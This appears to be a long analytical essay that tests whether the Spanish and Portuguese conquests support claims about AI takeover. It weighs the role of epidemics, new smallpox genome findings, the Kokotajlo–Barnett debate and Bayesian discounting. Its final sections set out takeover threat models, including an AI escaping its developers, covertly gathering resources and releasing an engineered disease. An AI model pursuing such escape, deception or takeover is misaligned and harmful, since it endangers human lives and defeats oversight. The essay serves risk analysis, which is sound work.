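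Huayna Capac had marched an army of highlanders along the same coast shortly before he died. People who grow up around bartonellosis often carry it with few symptoms, while newcomers die in large numbers. It killed at least 8,000 workers who came to build a railroad through one Peruvian valley around 1870. *Marching to Disaster* (Kiracofe and Marr 2003) adds that El Niño worsens outbreaks and spreads them to new areas, and argues that the emperor's last campaigns coincided with an El Niño.

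The main difficulty for the bartonellosis theory is the deaths in Cuzco, the Inca capital. Huayna Capac was in the north, some 1,500 kilometers away, when he learned that many of his relatives had already died there. A contagious virus could easily strike both places, but a disease that depends on sand flies would need suitable flies at both ends and infected travelers between them. Kiracofe and Marr point to a 1998 outbreak near Cuzco as evidence that bartonellosis can spread there. However, the researchers who studied that outbreak thought local adults were already partly immune. If that was also true in the 1520s, it is hard to see why so many of Cuzco's nobles died. Bartonellosis explains the death of an emperor who had just campaigned on the coast well, but it explains the epidemic as a whole less well. Smallpox or measles still seems somewhat more likely, and more than one disease may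 have been involved.

### The Camarones 9 study

In July 2026 the journal *Science* published the first ancient smallpox genomes from the Americas. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and the University of Chile had tested bones from 13 people buried at Camarones 9, an Inca-period cemetery near the coast of northern Chile. They found DNA of variola, the smallpox virus, in the thigh bones of a woman aged 30 to 35 and a man aged 18 to 20. Scientific American's *Chilean mummies reveal a lost lineage of smallpox* reports that the team was studying the ancestry of the region's people when Bruno Romero González, a doctoral student, suggested screening the samples for microbes.

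The two viral genomes were more than 99.9 percent identical, so the woman and the man probably caught smallpox in the same outbreak, or at least from the same circulating strain. Scott reports in *Ancient Smallpox DNA Hidden in Two Chilean Mummies* that neither had any detectable European ancestry. The other 11 people may have died before smallpox arrived or never caught it. CIDRAP adds that some may have had it but left no detectable DNA because their remains were not well preserved.

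The researchers then compared the virus with older and younger samples to build a family tree. The Chilean strain, which they named CAM9 and which is now extinct, falls between the strains of the Viking Age and those of recent centuries. It split from a European branch around 1296, so it cannot have developed separately in the Americas, and somebody must have carried it across the Atlantic after 1492. Its exact route is unknown because almost all the ancient smallpox genomes available for comparison come from Europe. But the study proves that Old World smallpox infected Indigenous people in what had been Inca territory.

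The DNA evidence does not show that smallpox reached the Andes before Pizarro. The two people lived between 1492 and 1631, and the suspected epidemic of 1524–28 covers only a few of those years. The epidemics that chroniclers recorded in Chile came well after the conquest. Scott lists a possible smallpox outbreak in 1554–56 and a more certain one in 1561. DNA cannot establish exactly when the two fell ill or whether smallpox killed them. The cemetery is also about 1,400 miles from Quito, so even a firm date in the 1520s would not identify the disease that killed Huayna Capac.

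The study does support the case for an early epidemic in one way. Smallpox was present in that community even though there was no known written record of it, so the lack of good documents from before 1558 is weaker evidence against smallpox than it might seem.

Other physical evidence is scarce. Two toddlers buried in Peru have bone lesions consistent with smallpox, but Archaeology's *Evidence of Smallpox Infection Dated to Peru's Early Colonial Period* places them after the Spaniards' arrival. Smithsonian magazine's *Archaeologists Analyze How Diseases Impacted Indigenous Populations in the Americas* (2026) describes a survey that found no documented mass burial from colonial-era smallpox anywhere it covered, from the Pacific Northwest to Peru. Archaeologists may not have found the graves yet, or nobody may have been left to dig them. Since the survey included Mexico, where the epidemic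 of 1520 is not in doubt, the lack of known mass graves is weak evidence about whether Peru had an epidemic.

### A milder virus in Europe

The Chilean genomes also bear on how dangerous smallpox was to the Spaniards. Zimmer (2026) explains in *The New York Times* that the virus lost one or two working genes per century. More than two dozen had stopped working by the Viking Age. The better-preserved Chilean genome had 49 missing or broken genes, and seventeenth- and eighteenth-century strains had lost even more. Many of these genes had probably helped the virus infect other animals. Without them, it may have multiplied more efficiently in human cells and so become deadlier to people.

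If so, the smallpox of 1520 was milder than the disease that terrified Europe in the 1700s. Hendrik Poinar, an expert on ancient smallpox who was not involved in the study, notes that no written records describe smallpox outbreaks in Viking-era northern Europe. He speculates that Europe's growing population later allowed deadlier strains to spread, because a virus that killed its host could still infect someone else. The idea that earlier smallpox was milder is inferred from damaged genes and missing records, and nobody has measured how deadly the Chilean strain was.

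A milder virus would fit McCaa's remark about sixteenth-century European smallpox. It would also make the epidemic asymmetry larger, because fewer Spanish children would have died acquiring the immunity that protected survivors as adults, while the virus could still devastate a population that had never been exposed to it.

### From a disputed succession to Pizarro

Whatever killed Huayna Capac and Ninan Cuyochi, their deaths left the throne open to rival claimants. The empire already had two centers of power. Garcilaso wrote that Huayna Capac had decided to spend the rest of his life in Quito, partly to strengthen Atahualpa's position there, while Huascar's support was in Cuzco. Garcilaso's mother came from the Cuzco nobility, which had suffered badly under Atahualpa, so he may have exaggerated the favoritism. The brothers might have fought even if their father had died of old age, but disease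 made war much more likely by killing the emperor and his chosen successor almost together, and it largely determined when the war came.

Pizarro landed in 1531, in the middle of this war. According to CIDRAP, provinces that the Incas had taken by force were also rebelling, and Pizarro allied himself with Atahualpa's opponents. The war explains Atahualpa's capture in November 1532 less well, because he had all but won by then and had a large army camped nearby. Pizarro captured him in an ambush that might have worked just as well on the ruler of a united empire. The war mattered more afterwards, when Huascar's supporters and the rebellious provinces had reasons to help the Spaniards, or at least not to fight them. Without that help, 168 men would have had great difficulty taking Cuzco, even with a captive emperor.

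If the disease was bartonellosis, Pizarro benefited from a crisis already under way but had no disease advantage. Bartonellosis was more dangerous to newcomers than to people who had grown up with it, and it killed a quarter of his own party.

If the epidemic that killed Huayna Capac was smallpox, the Spaniards had an immunity that the Incas lacked, but it helped them little. He died between four and eight years before Atahualpa's capture, while Cuitláhuac died about six months before the siege of Tenochtitlan. The epidemic had probably passed by the time Pizarro invaded, and its main effect on his campaign was the disputed succession. His men were not there when it struck, so they would have gained just as much from the dispute even if none of them had ever had smallpox. Their immunity would have helped them more in the outbreak of 1533, but by then Atahualpa was already a prisoner or dead.

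## Whether conquest precedents should be discounted for epidemic luck

Smallpox helped Cortés, and disease may have helped Pizarro by killing an emperor and his heir. Some readers of Kokotajlo's argument concluded that the conquests therefore tell us little about AI. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Disease was a major cause of the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru.
2. A misaligned AI would have no comparable help.
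3. So the conquests say little about whether an AI with few resources could take over.

These premises don't establish the conclusion, because a cause can be major without being necessary. A tailwind might account for most of a runner's winning margin even if she would have won without it. To dismiss the conquests as precedents, a critic has to show that the Spaniards would probably have failed without disease, and explain why Afonso succeeded in the Indian Ocean, where no epidemic helped him.

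### Barnett's objection and Kokotajlo's replies

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued for discounting the conquest precedents in an exchange with Kokotajlo after the original post appeared in February 2020. Kokotajlo had credited the conquests to technology and to skill in strategy and diplomacy. Barnett replied that historians mostly credit disease, citing Crosby, Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and Charles Mann's *1493*. He also cited estimates that Old World diseases killed 90 to 95 percent of the people of the Americas.

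Historians agree less than Barnett suggested. A University of Warwick lecture on the conquests lists disease as one of five explanations, alongside providence, technology, centralized Indigenous government and internal division. Dyck notes that R. Alan Covey's recent history of the Inca conquest plays down the disease and technology that Diamond stressed. Covey describes Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

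Barnett also had the order of events wrong for Mexico. He wrote that disease had destroyed American communities before the invaders arrived, but smallpox reached Mexico about a year after Cortés did.

Kokotajlo and Barnett also disagreed about who died. Kokotajlo had written that smallpox killed many on all sides, which Barnett called flatly incorrect because the victims were overwhelmingly Indigenous. Kokotajlo replied that most of the soldiers on both sides were Indigenous as well. Barnett accepted this but added that only the Spaniards prospered afterwards. Kokotajlo's point matters more for explaining the fall of Tenochtitlan, and Barnett's for explaining why the Spaniards could later dominate their own allies.

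Barnett cited Africa as evidence that disease had made the difference in the Americas. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although he judged many African states to be no more advanced than the Aztecs or Incas. Unlike them, Africans had immunity to Old World diseases. Kokotajlo argued that if malaria kept Europeans out of Africa, then Africa is no evidence that European weapons and diplomacy would have failed there without malaria. Both readings are possible because disease in Africa gave the invaders no help and also killed them in large numbers, and comparing Africa with Mexico cannot separate these two effects.

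Barnett thought an AI might create an equivalent of the colonizers' disease advantage by engineering a pandemic, and that people should study this danger directly instead of drawing lessons about small advantages from the conquistadors. He doubted that an AI would happen to emerge in a world already in disarray. Kokotajlo replied that civil wars and other wars are common, and that an AI might arrange a pandemic at a convenient time. His point about wars is the better reply, because a civil war creates openings even for an attacker too weak to arrange a pandemic.

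Late in the exchange, Barnett separated two claims that Kokotajlo's post had conflated. He fully agreed that small groups without much of an advantage can sometimes take over large areas, but disagreed that a small advantage is often sufficient by itself. Kokotajlo at one point combined the two, writing that "sometimes, a small group can reliably take over a large region". One good example is enough to show that this happens sometimes, but showing that it happens reliably requires a success rate.

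### The 90 percent argument

Kokotajlo repeatedly made an argument that he called the crux for him. If the Spaniards overcame a society 10,000 times their size after disease had removed 90 percent of its strength, they still overcame the equivalent of a society 1,000 times their size. He considered that nearly as remarkable, and argued that an AI would need only a crisis of similar severity to do the same.

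He illustrated the point with a hypothetical virus that kills 90 percent of asthmatic smokers over the age of 90. If MIT's mathematics department then published more theorems than the survivors, the virus would not explain the department's lead. Another critic objected that we know the mathematicians would have won without the virus, but nobody knows this about the conquistadors. The objection is correct, because the analogy shows that a large loss need not be the main cause of a defeat, but not that disease was a minor cause in Mexico.

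Barnett argued that a country that loses 90 percent of its people loses more than 90 percent of its power, because it has lost its chain of command and is hardly a country anymore. He could imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if 90 percent of Spaniards had died. Kokotajlo thought the Incas would still have lacked the technology and experience to do it.

According to a third participant's summary, which Barnett accepted as fairly accurate, Kokotajlo thinks a society that loses 90 percent of its population loses roughly 90 percent of its power, while Barnett thinks it loses something like 99.9 percent. On Barnett's figure, a mismatch of 10,000 to 1 shrinks to 10 to 1. Kokotajlo has said that, knowing only the Spaniards' equipment, he would have guessed they could beat a force about ten times their size. So if Barnett were right about the loss of power, the conquests would hardly be surprising.

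However, both men were reasoning about a loss that had not yet happened, since the 90 percent figure describes about a century of epidemics, war and forced labor. McCaa's estimate for the epidemic of 1520 is around 30 percent, which would reduce the ratio from 10,000 to 1 to 7,000 to 1. Even a loss of half, the top of his range, would leave it at 5,000 to 1. Kokotajlo noticed this himself in a later comment and put the early losses nearer 50 percent. On numbers alone, his argument is stronger than he first made it.

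The actual death toll also weakens Barnett's claim about collapse. After the epidemic, the Aztecs installed a new ruler, fought a siege of more than two months and captured 68 Spaniards in one day. A society that had lost 99.9 percent of its power could not have done this. The Incas remained dangerous too. Manco Inca, a puppet ruler installed by the Spaniards, later rebelled and, by Kokotajlo's account, wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though he failed to retake Cuzco.

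The critic who objected to the MIT analogy proposed a much lower threshold for collapse, writing that military historians consider casualties of 25 percent enough to finish an army as a fighting force. That may be true of a battle, where losses come within hours and frightened soldiers run. But the survivors in Tenochtitlan had about five months between the end of the epidemic and the start of the siege, long enough to reorganize. They were surely weaker, and many of their subject towns had stopped obeying them, but they could still act together.

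The arithmetic has a more basic problem than the death toll, which is the 10,000 to 1 ratio itself. Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, gives Cortés about 400 Spaniards, later more than 1,000, against an empire of about 6 million, or 15,000 to 1 at the start and about 6,000 to 1 later. These ratios compare soldiers with an entire population, including infants, and leave out nearly everyone who fought on Cortés's side.

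A fairer comparison uses Kokotajlo's figures for the final assault, in which Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The possible ratios range from 3.7 defenders per attacker to 2.5 attackers per defender, and neither extreme would be unusual for a war between neighbors.

Disease killed Cortés's indigenous allies as well as the Aztecs, so the deaths largely cancelled out, as Townsend argues. Defections had a double effect because each one took a warrior from one side and added one to the other. For example, if 200,000 warriors fought for the Aztecs and 100,000 for Cortés, 50,000 defections from the Aztec side would leave the armies equal at 150,000 each.

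So disease could decide the war mainly by changing whom people fought for. Kokotajlo reached the same conclusion and wrote that the dispute would be settled by knowing whether Cortés and Pizarro could have won allies about as well without disease. Cortés could win some, since Tlaxcala joined him before smallpox reached Mexico. According to a Washington Independent Review of Books review of a history by Fernando Cervantes, subject kingdoms were eager to ally with him because they resented Aztec demands. But other towns changed sides in 1521, when Cuitláhuac was dead and his successor had not had time to frighten them. Smallpox contributed to those defections, but nobody can say how much.

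A further reason to distrust the 10,000-to-1 figure came up in the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, when another participant argued that if each victory makes the next one easier, the size of the final conquest depends mostly on how much there is to conquer. The richest people in the world got there by being good enough to stay on top of a business that could grow to the size of the world economy, not by being a million times smarter or luckier than average. By the same reasoning, Cortés's ratio would have been larger if the Aztec empire had been larger, though his advantages might have been the same. Kokotajlo agreed completely and called his multiplier a "non-starter". If it is, the 90 percent argument is no longer useful to either side, because neither 10,000 to 1 nor 1,000 to 1 measures how strong an attacker has to be.

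### Kokotajlo's changes of mind

Kokotajlo based the original post on Wikipedia articles. After the exchange with Barnett and others, he qualified his claim about small forces with the words "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He then started reading histories, and in his talk that June he said he had learned a great deal but had not changed his overall opinion. He eventually withdrew the caveat, writing that he had read "three giant history books" and that his original claims were correct.

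To his credit, before he got far into the first book, he published predictions of what he would conclude, with a confidence level for each, and he scored them after he finished reading. Four of the predictions were about disease.

| Prediction | Confidence | Kokotajlo's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The number of Cortés's allies that disease killed was within a factor of ten of the number of enemies it killed | 80% | Correct |
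| Cortés had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without disease | 80% | Correct, and the chance was possibly above 50 percent |
| The book would contain evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Probably not |
| Pizarro would have done as well against a naturally smaller population in the same civil war | 70% | Correct |

These results provide weaker support than they appear to. One person wrote the questions, read the book and graded the answers, and a commenter pointed out that the criteria were vague. "Within a factor of ten" would be true even if smallpox had killed nine Aztecs for every ally. The prediction about Pizarro assumes the civil war, although the main way disease could have helped him was by starting it.

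The 10 percent threshold also does not settle the dispute with Barnett. If Cortés had a 60 percent chance of winning with the epidemic and a 15 percent chance without it, Kokotajlo's prediction would be correct even though disease had quadrupled the chance of success. But a 15 percent chance of an AI taking over the world would still be worrying, so the prediction does support the modest version of his thesis.

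Kokotajlo based his verdict on Cortés partly on the claim that Cortés had ruled all of Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and lost control only because his men massacred nobles at a festival while he was away. Townsend's work makes that early rule doubtful. Kokotajlo's better evidence is from the march inland, when, by his count, Cortés's force of about 500 won seven pitched battles against armies 5 to 50 times larger. But Kokotajlo recognized that any one of several city-states could have destroyed the expedition by attacking for several days in a row, and Hassig thinks Tlaxcala was close to doing so.

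The prediction about later control probably deserved a different grade, because Cortés gained from influencing who succeeded the rulers that smallpox killed. Kokotajlo admitted he may have forgotten this prediction by the time he reached the relevant chapters.

His main source was also old. He described it as a 1,400-page work that a blind Harvard historian wrote in the 1830s, and a commenter objected that historians of that time wrote unreflectively and lacked many documents that scholars have now. The book is William Prescott's, and Dyck gives later publication dates, 1843 for the volumes on Mexico and 1847 for those on Peru. Even so, Prescott wrote before anyone understood what caused infectious disease, and more than a century before Crosby, so he was likely to give disease too little weight.

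Prescott is also a poor guide to the Spaniards' numbers. Dyck calls the question of how a small group of Spaniards defeated massive empires "misleading", and partly attributes its popularity to Prescott's influence. The newer histories examine how so many different groups came to fight on the same side. They give disease less weight than Barnett does, but they also give the Spaniards' skill less weight than Kokotajlo does.

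The three books he relied on included Prescott's and also Mann's *1493*, which Barnett had cited as evidence that disease was the main cause. He and Barnett drew opposite conclusions from it, so more reading alone seems unlikely to settle the question.

### Devereaux on overdetermination

The military historian Bret Devereaux calls the outcome of the European conquests in the Americas "wildly overdetermined" in ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), an essay about how a strategy game models the rise of Europe. An outcome is overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. He lists germs, steel, horses, ocean-going ships and disciplined infantry formations, and argues that any one of these would probably have given a complex farming society from the Old World an overwhelming military advantage.

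Most of the technology on the list was already ancient by 1519. A Roman legion or a Han Chinese army from fifteen centuries earlier would have had many of the same advantages, if it could have crossed the ocean. According to Devereaux, Native American armies were thousands of years behind their Old World counterparts in military technology, though Native American societies were often not behind in other fields.

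If he is right, disease was not necessary, and Barnett's reason for discounting the conquests fails. Kokotajlo's reason for citing them would fail too, because he wants an example of a force whose technology was better "but not that much better", and a lead of thousands of years is too large for that. On this view, the conquests show that an enormous advantage can defeat superior numbers, which nobody in the AI debate doubts.

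Kokotajlo replied that he saw no strong conflict. He agreed that technology was the main factor, but doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico. He also explained that by a small advantage he had meant one that looks small beforehand. The Spanish army did not look fundamentally different from the Aztec one on paper, since both consisted mainly of men on foot with shields and hand weapons, and it became clear how much the differences mattered only after the fighting. An AI's improvements to drones or rockets might look just as minor at first.

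That is a reasonable point, but it changes the claim from "small advantages are enough to win wars" to "we can misjudge advantages, because ones that look small can be large." The conquests support the second claim better, and it holds however much smallpox contributed to them.

Devereaux's view also conflicts with Restall's. Devereaux holds that each of several advantages was sufficient, while Restall holds that disease, native disunity and steel were each necessary. The conflict is partly due to a difference in scope. Devereaux is discussing whole societies over a long period, and concludes that whichever one first managed to put an army in the Americas was very likely to conquer them. Restall is discussing particular expeditions, many of which failed despite having steel, horses and ships. It could therefore both be true that Europe would have prevailed eventually and that Cortés needed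 every advantage he had.

### Selection bias and the expeditions that failed

Selection bias arises when someone chooses cases by their outcome. If 2 of 20 small expeditions succeed, a reader who studies only those 2 sees a success rate of 100 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent. That reader could also wrongly credit the winners' horses for their success, even if the 18 expeditions that failed had horses too.

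Kokotajlo anticipated the charge of cherry-picking and denied it. He argued that three men from one small corner of the world conquered three separate regions within a few decades, which is too much to put down to luck or genius. He had not heard of Afonso when he started the post. He guessed from Cortés and Pizarro that a third case should exist, and found one in about 20 minutes, according to his talk. His search was a test of sorts, but an easy one to pass because expeditions were constant in that age, and finding one more success does not show how many expeditions failed.

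He had a better defense, which is that the Spaniards conquered the two largest states in the Americas, the Aztec and Inca empires. Choosing cases by the size of the target avoids choosing them by outcome. But the largest targets may also have been the easiest for a small force to conquer, because each empire had many resentful subjects and a single ruler whom the Spaniards could seize. A commenter on the predictions made this point about the Maya, whose many separate states proved much harder to conquer. Today's world is more like the Maya than the Incas in this respect, since it has nearly 200 governments and no single ruler.

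Kokotajlo's estimates of the number of failures have varied. In the post, he denies that the conquistadors had many failed attempts and only a few successes. In the talk, he mentioned perhaps 6 to 12 parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something like it. Elsewhere he guessed that there were one or two comparable failures for each success, a success rate of a third to a half. Restall thinks that failures outnumbered successes. Nobody in the debate has produced a full list of expeditions, so any success rate is a guess.

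Some of the failures are still informative. *Panfilo de Narvaez* (Christians Read, 2019) recounts that Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, later landed about 400 men in Florida, intending to conquer everything from there to Texas. Eight years later, only four of them were left in that whole area. He had roughly as many men as Cortés and similar weapons, and the people he met had no more inherited or acquired protection against smallpox than the Aztecs did. But Florida had no empire to take over, so there were no rebellious provinces to recruit and no capital full of food. Juan Ponce de León had already died trying to found a colony there.

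In Yucatán, Maya warriors killed around half of the first Spanish expedition in 1517. Francisco de Montejo then failed twice to conquer the peninsula, in the late 1520s and early 1530s. The Spaniards gained a lasting hold only in the 1540s, and the last independent Maya kingdom survived until 1697.

The Mapuche of southern Chile held out longer still, keeping their independence until the 1880s. They killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553, and around 1600 they drove the Spaniards from nearly all the land south of the Biobío River. Smallpox had reached Chile by 1561, so they did not escape Old World disease.

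Other expeditions failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the defenders. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, tried to seize the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. According to Dyck's summary, he lost many of his people crossing the snowbound Andes, then learned that another Spaniard had already founded Quito.

All these peoples were susceptible to the same diseases, but their outcomes ranged from defeat within two years to more than three centuries of independence. Susceptibility therefore cannot have been enough to let a small force win. This is evidence against the simplest form of Barnett's explanation, in which the invaders only had to wait for everyone to die. It doesn't show that disease was unimportant in Mexico, because the timing of an epidemic can help invaders in one war and not in another. The timing of epidemics in Florida is especially unclear.

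The failures also count against Kokotajlo's explanation, because Narváez and Montejo lost despite having the technology and experience to which he attributes the successes. Their defeats suggest that a small force also needed something else, most likely an existing political system that it could split and then take over.

A low success rate is only partly reassuring. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay that uses the precedent without mentioning disease, argues that the Aztecs could have beaten Cortés if events had gone slightly differently. It suggests that he attacked early because other Europeans might have got there first, and that competing AI systems could act rashly for the same reason. Humans might then defeat the first attempt. But if each of five independent attempts had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is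 $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, since a failed one would put people on their guard. The Aztecs did not have good enough news of earlier Spanish conquests to act on.

### Afonso's conquests

Afonso's campaigns are a good test of what a small force can do without an epidemic. The peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with smallpox as long as Europeans had, and they had cannons, sometimes more than he did. He was usually outnumbered, but he took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz within a few years. His success makes it unlikely that the Spanish conquests owed everything to disease.

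Barnett thought the case was too different to help, because Afonso mostly took trading ports and successful military campaigns are common in history. Kokotajlo answered that Malacca was a state in its own right, with far more people and soldiers than Afonso had. That is true, but the difference between a port and an empire still matters, because a fleet can concentrate its whole strength against one harbor and then supply the garrison by sea. One reader of the post, drawing on a study of ancient logistics, noted that a single ship could carry about as much as 4,000 horses could. Afonso never had to march into the interior of India, where he would have lost this advantage.

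Afonso's ships may also have been more than a small advantage. Devereaux considers Portuguese warships practically unbeatable in the region at the time, because local shipbuilders built ships differently. Kokotajlo points out that Afonso also won many land battles, so ships cannot explain everything. But in most of those battles, he was attacking ports from the sea or defending ports he had already taken. He sailed away where the local defenses held, as at Aden in 1513.

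Britain, not Portugal, built an empire in India, long after the Portuguese had taken their ports. Barnett said that these later conquerors came with vast fleets and a large lead in technology. Kokotajlo replied that the fleets were a result of earlier conquests, and that the British East India Company was heavily outnumbered at Plassey in 1757, the battle that gave the Company its first major territory. The Company was by then a rich corporation with Indian soldiers and a century and a half of experience in the country, so Plassey is a better model for a powerful AI company than for a lone AI in a laboratory.

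Afonso's record is decent evidence that a small force can seize valuable, exposed positions without help from disease, but little evidence that it can take over a whole society. For an AI, the equivalent of what Afonso did would be something like seizing and holding a few data centers or a shipping network.

### How much support a discount removes

Suppose that somebody does decide to discount the conquests for disease. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what this does to their view of AI. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a small advantage suffices for a takeover in ordinary times, and let $E$ be the success of the Spanish conquests. Then

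$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}.$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Assuming a 20 percent probability for $H$, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. In a hypothetical case where disease played no part, conquests like these might have a 50 percent chance of happening if small advantages suffice and a 10 percent chance if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the odds rise to 1.25 and the probability to about 56 percent.

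A severe epidemic that spares the attackers makes the conquests much easier to explain even if small advantages do not normally suffice, so their probability under that hypothesis might be 40 percent instead of 10. The likelihood ratio then drops to 50 divided by 40, or 1.25, and the odds rise only to 0.3125, which is a probability of about 24 percent.

Somebody who had reached 56 percent and then learned about smallpox should therefore come down to 24 percent, which is still above the 20 percent they started with. If disease explains everything, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability returns to 20 percent. Discounting a precedent can remove only the support that the precedent gave, though a fall this large can feel like evidence that AI takeover is unlikely. A person who already thought takeover likely for other reasons, such as the speed at which AI systems work or the ease of copying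 them, has no reason to think it less likely after reading about smallpox.

Evidence lowers the probability of a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is false, and the failed expeditions are evidence of this kind. Suppose Afonso's success has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the failures together have one of 0.7. Afonso's success then raises the probability from the discounted 24 percent to about 32 percent, and the failures lower it to about 25 percent. With these numbers, the failures matter about as much as Afonso's success, though they get far less attention in the debate.

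The calculation should also not treat Mexico and Peru as independent cases. Doing so, with a likelihood ratio of 5 for each, would raise the probability from 20 to 86 percent. But Pizarro met Cortés before he set out, and planned to capture the emperor as Cortés had done. Both men attacked large centralized empires with discontented subjects, and disease may have helped both of them. Because the cases are so similar, the second adds only a little evidence to the first.

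The size of the discount also depends on the hypothesis. Kokotajlo's withdrawn caveat amounted to the claim that a small advantage is enough during a crisis. For that claim, the epidemic is part of the conditions, so there is much less to discount. The Spaniards did win in a crisis, but it is unclear how much of their success was due to the epidemic largely sparing them. An AI that depended on the same power stations and workers as its opponents might not be spared in a crisis.

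## Pathogens that harm humans but not AI systems

An epidemic would not directly harm an AI, because software cannot catch a human disease. On immunity alone, an AI would have a greater advantage than Cortés had in the smallpox epidemic of 1520. A Spaniard was safe from smallpox as an adult only if he had survived it as a child, and other diseases could still kill him. An AI needs no earlier exposure, and no mutation will let a human virus infect a computer.

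An AI would be completely immune to human pathogens, but the people helping it would not be. Cortés's allies, who did most of his fighting, were as susceptible to smallpox as the Aztecs. An AI without robots would also need people to act for it, and they could catch whatever everyone else caught, so its side as a whole might be no better protected than the army that took Tenochtitlan.

### Karnofsky's argument

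Holden Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, even with roughly human abilities, because there could be so many of them.

He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes about $10^{30}$ computer operations and that running one copy takes about $10^{14}$ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for $10^{30}/10^{14} = 10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million years. Its developer could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Those copies could earn money to pay for more copies.

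Disease plays almost no part in Karnofsky's argument. He mentions biological weapons only as an example of what a large population of AIs might develop, and he does not argue that AIs would benefit from being immune. He discusses their lack of bodies as a handicap they could overcome by recruiting human allies or operating robots remotely.

His main scenario also differs from the Spanish conquests, because an attacker with hundreds of millions of skilled workers does not need an epidemic to even the numbers. He also considers a world in which people run very few AIs, and a single one breaks into enough servers to copy itself, then recruits a few people. That AI starts out more like Cortés, but it still wins by increasing its numbers.

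### The disease in the Sable story

Disease is central to a story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The story follows Sable, a fictional AI that escapes the control of the company that built it. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable spends months secretly gathering money, computing power and human helpers. It comes to fear that somebody will build a rival AI. It creates a contagious disease to weaken human control without destroying the infrastructure it still depends on.

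Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead. The survivors rely on treatments designed by a smaller version of Sable, and the world devotes all its specialized AI chips to running that version. So many workers have died that nobody resists automation any longer, and robots begin to fill their jobs. Sable later becomes far more intelligent and no longer needs people.

The death toll in the story is about a third of McCaa's estimate for Mexico in 1520, but Sable gains more from the disease than Cortés did. Cortés gained some influence over who succeeded the dead rulers, whereas everyone who falls ill in the story needs Sable's help to survive. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book, confirms that Sable deliberately chooses a disease that will make people turn to it for a cure. Like the chiefs of Fiji, who caught their epidemic at conferences,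 many AI researchers attend a conference during the early spread, so the disease kills a disproportionate number of them.

To do this, Sable first had to build a version of itself specialized in biomedicine, according to passages from the book quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video version of the story. Yudkowsky and Soares present such details as illustrations and predict only the ending, that humanity would lose to a superintelligent AI. The story describes how an AI could benefit from human illness, but it is not evidence that an AI with few resources could cause an epidemic.

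### A weapon whose difficulty counts

Nearly everyone could be susceptible to a new disease, as nearly everyone in Mexico was to smallpox. An extreme example is mirror bacteria, which would be made from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Nobody is known to have made any, and 38 scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that nobody should. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape many of the defenses of people, animals and plants. People who survived smallpox became immune to it, but the immune system itself might work poorly against mirror bacteria.

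An AI that released a disease could choose the date, whereas Cortés had no control over when the epidemic reached Tenochtitlan. The effect on leadership is harder to predict. The Aztec empire suffered badly when Cuitláhuac died, but most modern governments have rules of succession and many officials who can take over, so paralyzing them would take more deaths. Medical defenses could also limit the harm.

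An engineered disease clearly fails the condition that the harm require no planning or effort from the attackers. An AI that could create and release one in secret would already have large advantages, so an assessment has to count the difficulty of doing so, as it would for any other weapon.

Deliberate attempts to spread disease have so far done far less harm than accidental spread. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes this comparison with colonial disease, which killed mostly without anyone intending it. In 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst did plot to infect Native Americans. About a hundred people died of disease in the Ohio Country that year, but it is unclear how many of those deaths the plot caused. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen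 biological attacks in history. The deadliest in modern US history killed five people.

A rearrangement of the earlier equation for a small force's chance of success separates what the disease contributes:

$$P(S) = P(S \mid \neg A) + P(A)\,[P(S \mid A) - P(S \mid \neg A)].$$

The second term is the contribution of the epidemic asymmetry. When the attacker has to create the disease, both $P(A)$ and the difference in brackets depend on how capable the attacker is. The following numbers are invented to show the pattern.

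| Attacker | Chance of creating and releasing the disease | Chance of takeover without it | Chance of takeover with it | Added by the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 1% | 1% | 30% | 0.3 points |
| Moderately strong AI | 40% | 10% | 50% | 16 points |
| Very strong AI | 90% | 80% | 90% | 9 points |

An epidemic would multiply the weak AI's chance of takeover by 30, but the weak AI can hardly ever cause one. The very strong AI usually can, but it would probably take over without one. An engineered disease therefore makes the most difference for an AI of intermediate strength, whereas the conquest precedents are supposed to be evidence about weak attackers.

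This pattern depends on an AI's ability in biology rising with its other powers, which may not happen. An AI built for medical research might be excellent at biology but have no money, no allies and little skill at deceiving people. For such an AI, a disease could require far fewer resources than an army, and the 1 percent in the table would be too low. But it would still need skills beyond biology to get the physical work done unnoticed.

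### A pandemic the AI did not cause

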